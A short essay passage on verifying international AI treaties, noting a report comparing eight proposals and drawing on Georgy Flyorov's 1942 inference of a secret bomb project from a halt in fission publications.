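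*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight treaty proposals, two of which would monitor where AI researchers work. Changes in what researchers publish can also point to a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Their silence was informative because they had recently been publishing freely. The leading American AI companies already keep many of their best methods to themselves, so if they stopped publishing, a foreign observer would learn much less from it than Flyorov did.
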